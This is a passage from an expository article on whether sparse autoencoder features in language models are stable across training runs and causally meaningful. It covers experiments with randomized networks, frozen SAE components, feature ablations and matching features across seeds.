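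These features could also be perfectly stable. If the 1,000 vectors all point in different directions, the earlier argument about lines through the origin applies, and every successful run with 1,000 atoms and one active atom per input would find the same animals.

The two descriptions make different predictions about new inputs. If we set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, the network draws one, even if its training data included no unicorns. Someone who knew the attributes could predict this drawing, but the list of 1,000 animals has no entry for a unicorn.

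The example is less troubling for language models, which perform many tasks but only a few at a time. An SAE with 16,384 atoms covering 300 such tasks would have about 55 atoms for each, enough to represent the fifty attributes of animals but not 1,000 separate animals. The sparsity penalty is still lower when each animal has its own atom, and a larger dictionary could include more of these atoms. This fits the earlier finding that atoms in large dictionaries are often approximately sums of atoms from smaller ones.

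A language model might also use both descriptions. Some of its circuits could read the "elephant" direction to retrieve facts about elephants, while others read "furriness" to judge whether an animal might trigger allergies. No dictionary's weights could then match all the values these circuits read, because the animal atoms alone add up to the activation vector, and so do the attribute atoms. Including both at full strength would give twice the vector. Halving all the weights would correct the sum, but a circuit that reads only "elephant" would then seem to get half its input from the elephant atom and half from fifty attributes.

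One objection is that if an elephant is just a sum of attributes, the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is only a common combination of them. The reply is that a circuit that stores facts about elephants responds to that specific combination, and describing the circuit in terms of fifty separate attributes would hide what it does. Both sides agree that it matters how later layers use a direction, which an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations does not learn.

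A claim about SAE features therefore requires more than stability. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, lists three assumptions for SAEs: the SAE recovers the network's true feature basis instead of an arbitrary rotation, the features do not consist of simpler ones, and each feature stands for a single concept. A seed test can provide evidence against the first assumption but does not address the other two.

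Barez and colleagues warn that a feature can have one clear meaning and help to reconstruct activations without being a causally meaningful unit. They describe making the SAE's description more accurate by keeping the SAE fixed and fine-tuning the language model until its activations are sparse sums of the SAE's atoms. This largely preserves the model's performance. If the atoms are also close enough to being at right angles to each other, each activation vector has a unique code. However, this description applies to the fine-tuned network, and the original may have computed differently.

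### Networks with random weights

A feature may also recur because of a pattern in the text. To test how much of an SAE's apparent success comes from the text, researchers train SAEs on untrained networks.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, and with the models before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so the same word never had the same representation twice.

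For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on the text that activated the feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens activated it. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomized networks was wider in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

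A random network can produce interpretable features because it still gives each token a consistent starting vector and passes some of that information on. Heap and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be describing this simple computation correctly. A good description therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the network learned. The features did differ between trained and randomized networks. In the trained networks, features in later layers tended to activate on a wider variety of tokens, while those in the randomized networks still mostly activated on one or a few.

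Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed test on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of the random model's features could still score well, so they did not distinguish it from the trained model, but the share of stable features was far lower across a wide range of cosine thresholds.

The experiment shows that training makes features more repeatable, but not that the trained network uses each stable feature. The collapse in stability for the random network may also depend on dictionary size. If that network's features mostly represent single tokens, 16,384 atoms are too few for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, and each run may cover a different set of tokens. A dictionary with an atom for every token might be stable even for a random network. Repeating the experiment with larger dictionaries would test this.

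### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead and left the network intact. They trained SAEs on several layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder version, the atoms keep their random starting directions throughout training.
- In the soft-frozen version, each atom can move, but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
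- In the frozen encoder version, the rows of the encoder matrix stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the atoms.

The soft-frozen SAEs performed almost as well as ordinary ones. With 160 active atoms, a JumpReLU SAE explained 85 percent of the variance and its soft-frozen version explained 79 percent. Feature descriptions scored 0.90 for a BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for its soft-frozen version. Even the SAE with a frozen decoder matched the ordinary BatchTopK SAE on sparse probing, with both scoring 0.70 at 225 active atoms. An SAE has tens of thousands of atoms, so some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

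Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether features can be used to edit facts in the network's output. Before an edit, the network predicts France as the country for Paris and French as the language. The researchers replaced some of the SAE's weights for "Paris" with its weights for "Tokyo". An edit succeeds if the network then predicts Japan as the country but still predicts French as the language. Ordinary BatchTopK SAEs scored about 0.73 with 160 or more active atoms, and soft-frozen ones scored up to 0.78.

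These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than the word "random" suggests. A minimum cosine of 0.8 lets an atom turn by up to 37 degrees, and its encoder can learn freely. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. The frozen decoder explained only 58 percent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, while the frozen encoder explained 60 percent and scored 0.63. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

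The restricted SAEs would probably fail a seed test. If random atoms are spread evenly, the best matches between two frozen dictionaries of 73,728 atoms in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1. Two soft-frozen atoms that start at right angles reach a cosine of 0.36 if both turn as far as they can toward a third direction perpendicular to both. An SAE could do well on the usual tests with hardly any stable features, so stability provides information that those tests do not.

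### Removing stable and unstable features

A more direct way to find out whether a network uses a feature is to remove it. Gerasimov and colleagues set the weights of randomly chosen features to zero, put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2, and measured the change in explained variance and in next-word prediction. Unstable features are active on 0.18 percent of tokens and stable ones on 0.44 percent, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Four unstable features are together active about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature, but removing the stable features still did far more damage on both measures.

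This is the best evidence that stable features matter more to the network, but it concerns groups and averages. Stable features also have large weights more often, and removing a larger contribution should do more damage. Frequent, strong features reduce the reconstruction error most, so training probably finds them more reliably for the same reason that removing them does more damage. One could separate the effect of stability from that of size by comparing stable and unstable features that are active equally often and contribute vectors of equal length.

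An average over ordinary text can also hide a feature that matters only rarely. If removing a feature raises the prediction loss by 5 on one token in a million, the average rises by only 0.000005. The experiment therefore cannot show that unstable features are unimportant on the inputs where they are active.

Stable and unstable features also tend to respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3 percent of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent of the unstable descriptions and 32.0 percent of the stable ones. Given only the description, GPT-5 could tell whether a feature was stable with 88 percent accuracy. But a network can still use information about parts of words. In the spelling experiments of Chanin and colleagues, Gemma used the "starts with S" direction contained in a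 feature for the word "short".

### Removing a feature and its match

If two SAEs have found the same feature, removing it through either should have the same effect on the network's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this, and a match passes if the two effects differ by only a small amount relative to the first.

Comparing the effects of removing two atoms can reveal differences that their cosine similarity doesn't show. Suppose the atoms point in the same direction, but the second SAE gives its atom half the weight. Removing the second atom then subtracts a vector half as long. If the output changes in proportion, the second effect is half as large as the first, even though the cosine is 1.

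A single match may also fail because the second SAE splits the feature into several. The paper therefore builds replacements from up to eight of the second SAE's features, adding them one at a time and choosing each to bring their total contribution as close as possible to the original feature's. It also fits a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features. Success with the full sum would be weaker evidence of agreement, because it could show only that the second dictionary contains the same information in some combination.

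Atoms that match across runs and have the same effect when removed may still not be units of the network's computation. In the animal-drawing network, removing the "giraffe" atom from either run would ruin drawings of giraffes, because both atoms contain all fifty attributes, which the network uses.

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes the behavior, from causal role, which is what the component does. In their example from neuroscience, briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their song, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect comes partly from the disruption of other regions. In language models, later components can compensate for a removed attention head, so removal may also understate what a component normally does.

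Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's role by deriving predictions from a specific account of what it does, including which quantities should change after an intervention and which should not. For the animal-drawing network, one could change only the tail length and check whether the rest of the drawing stays the same, then try combinations of attributes that no known animal has. Successful predictions would be evidence that the attributes are units of computation, even if a "giraffe" feature kept appearing in new training runs.
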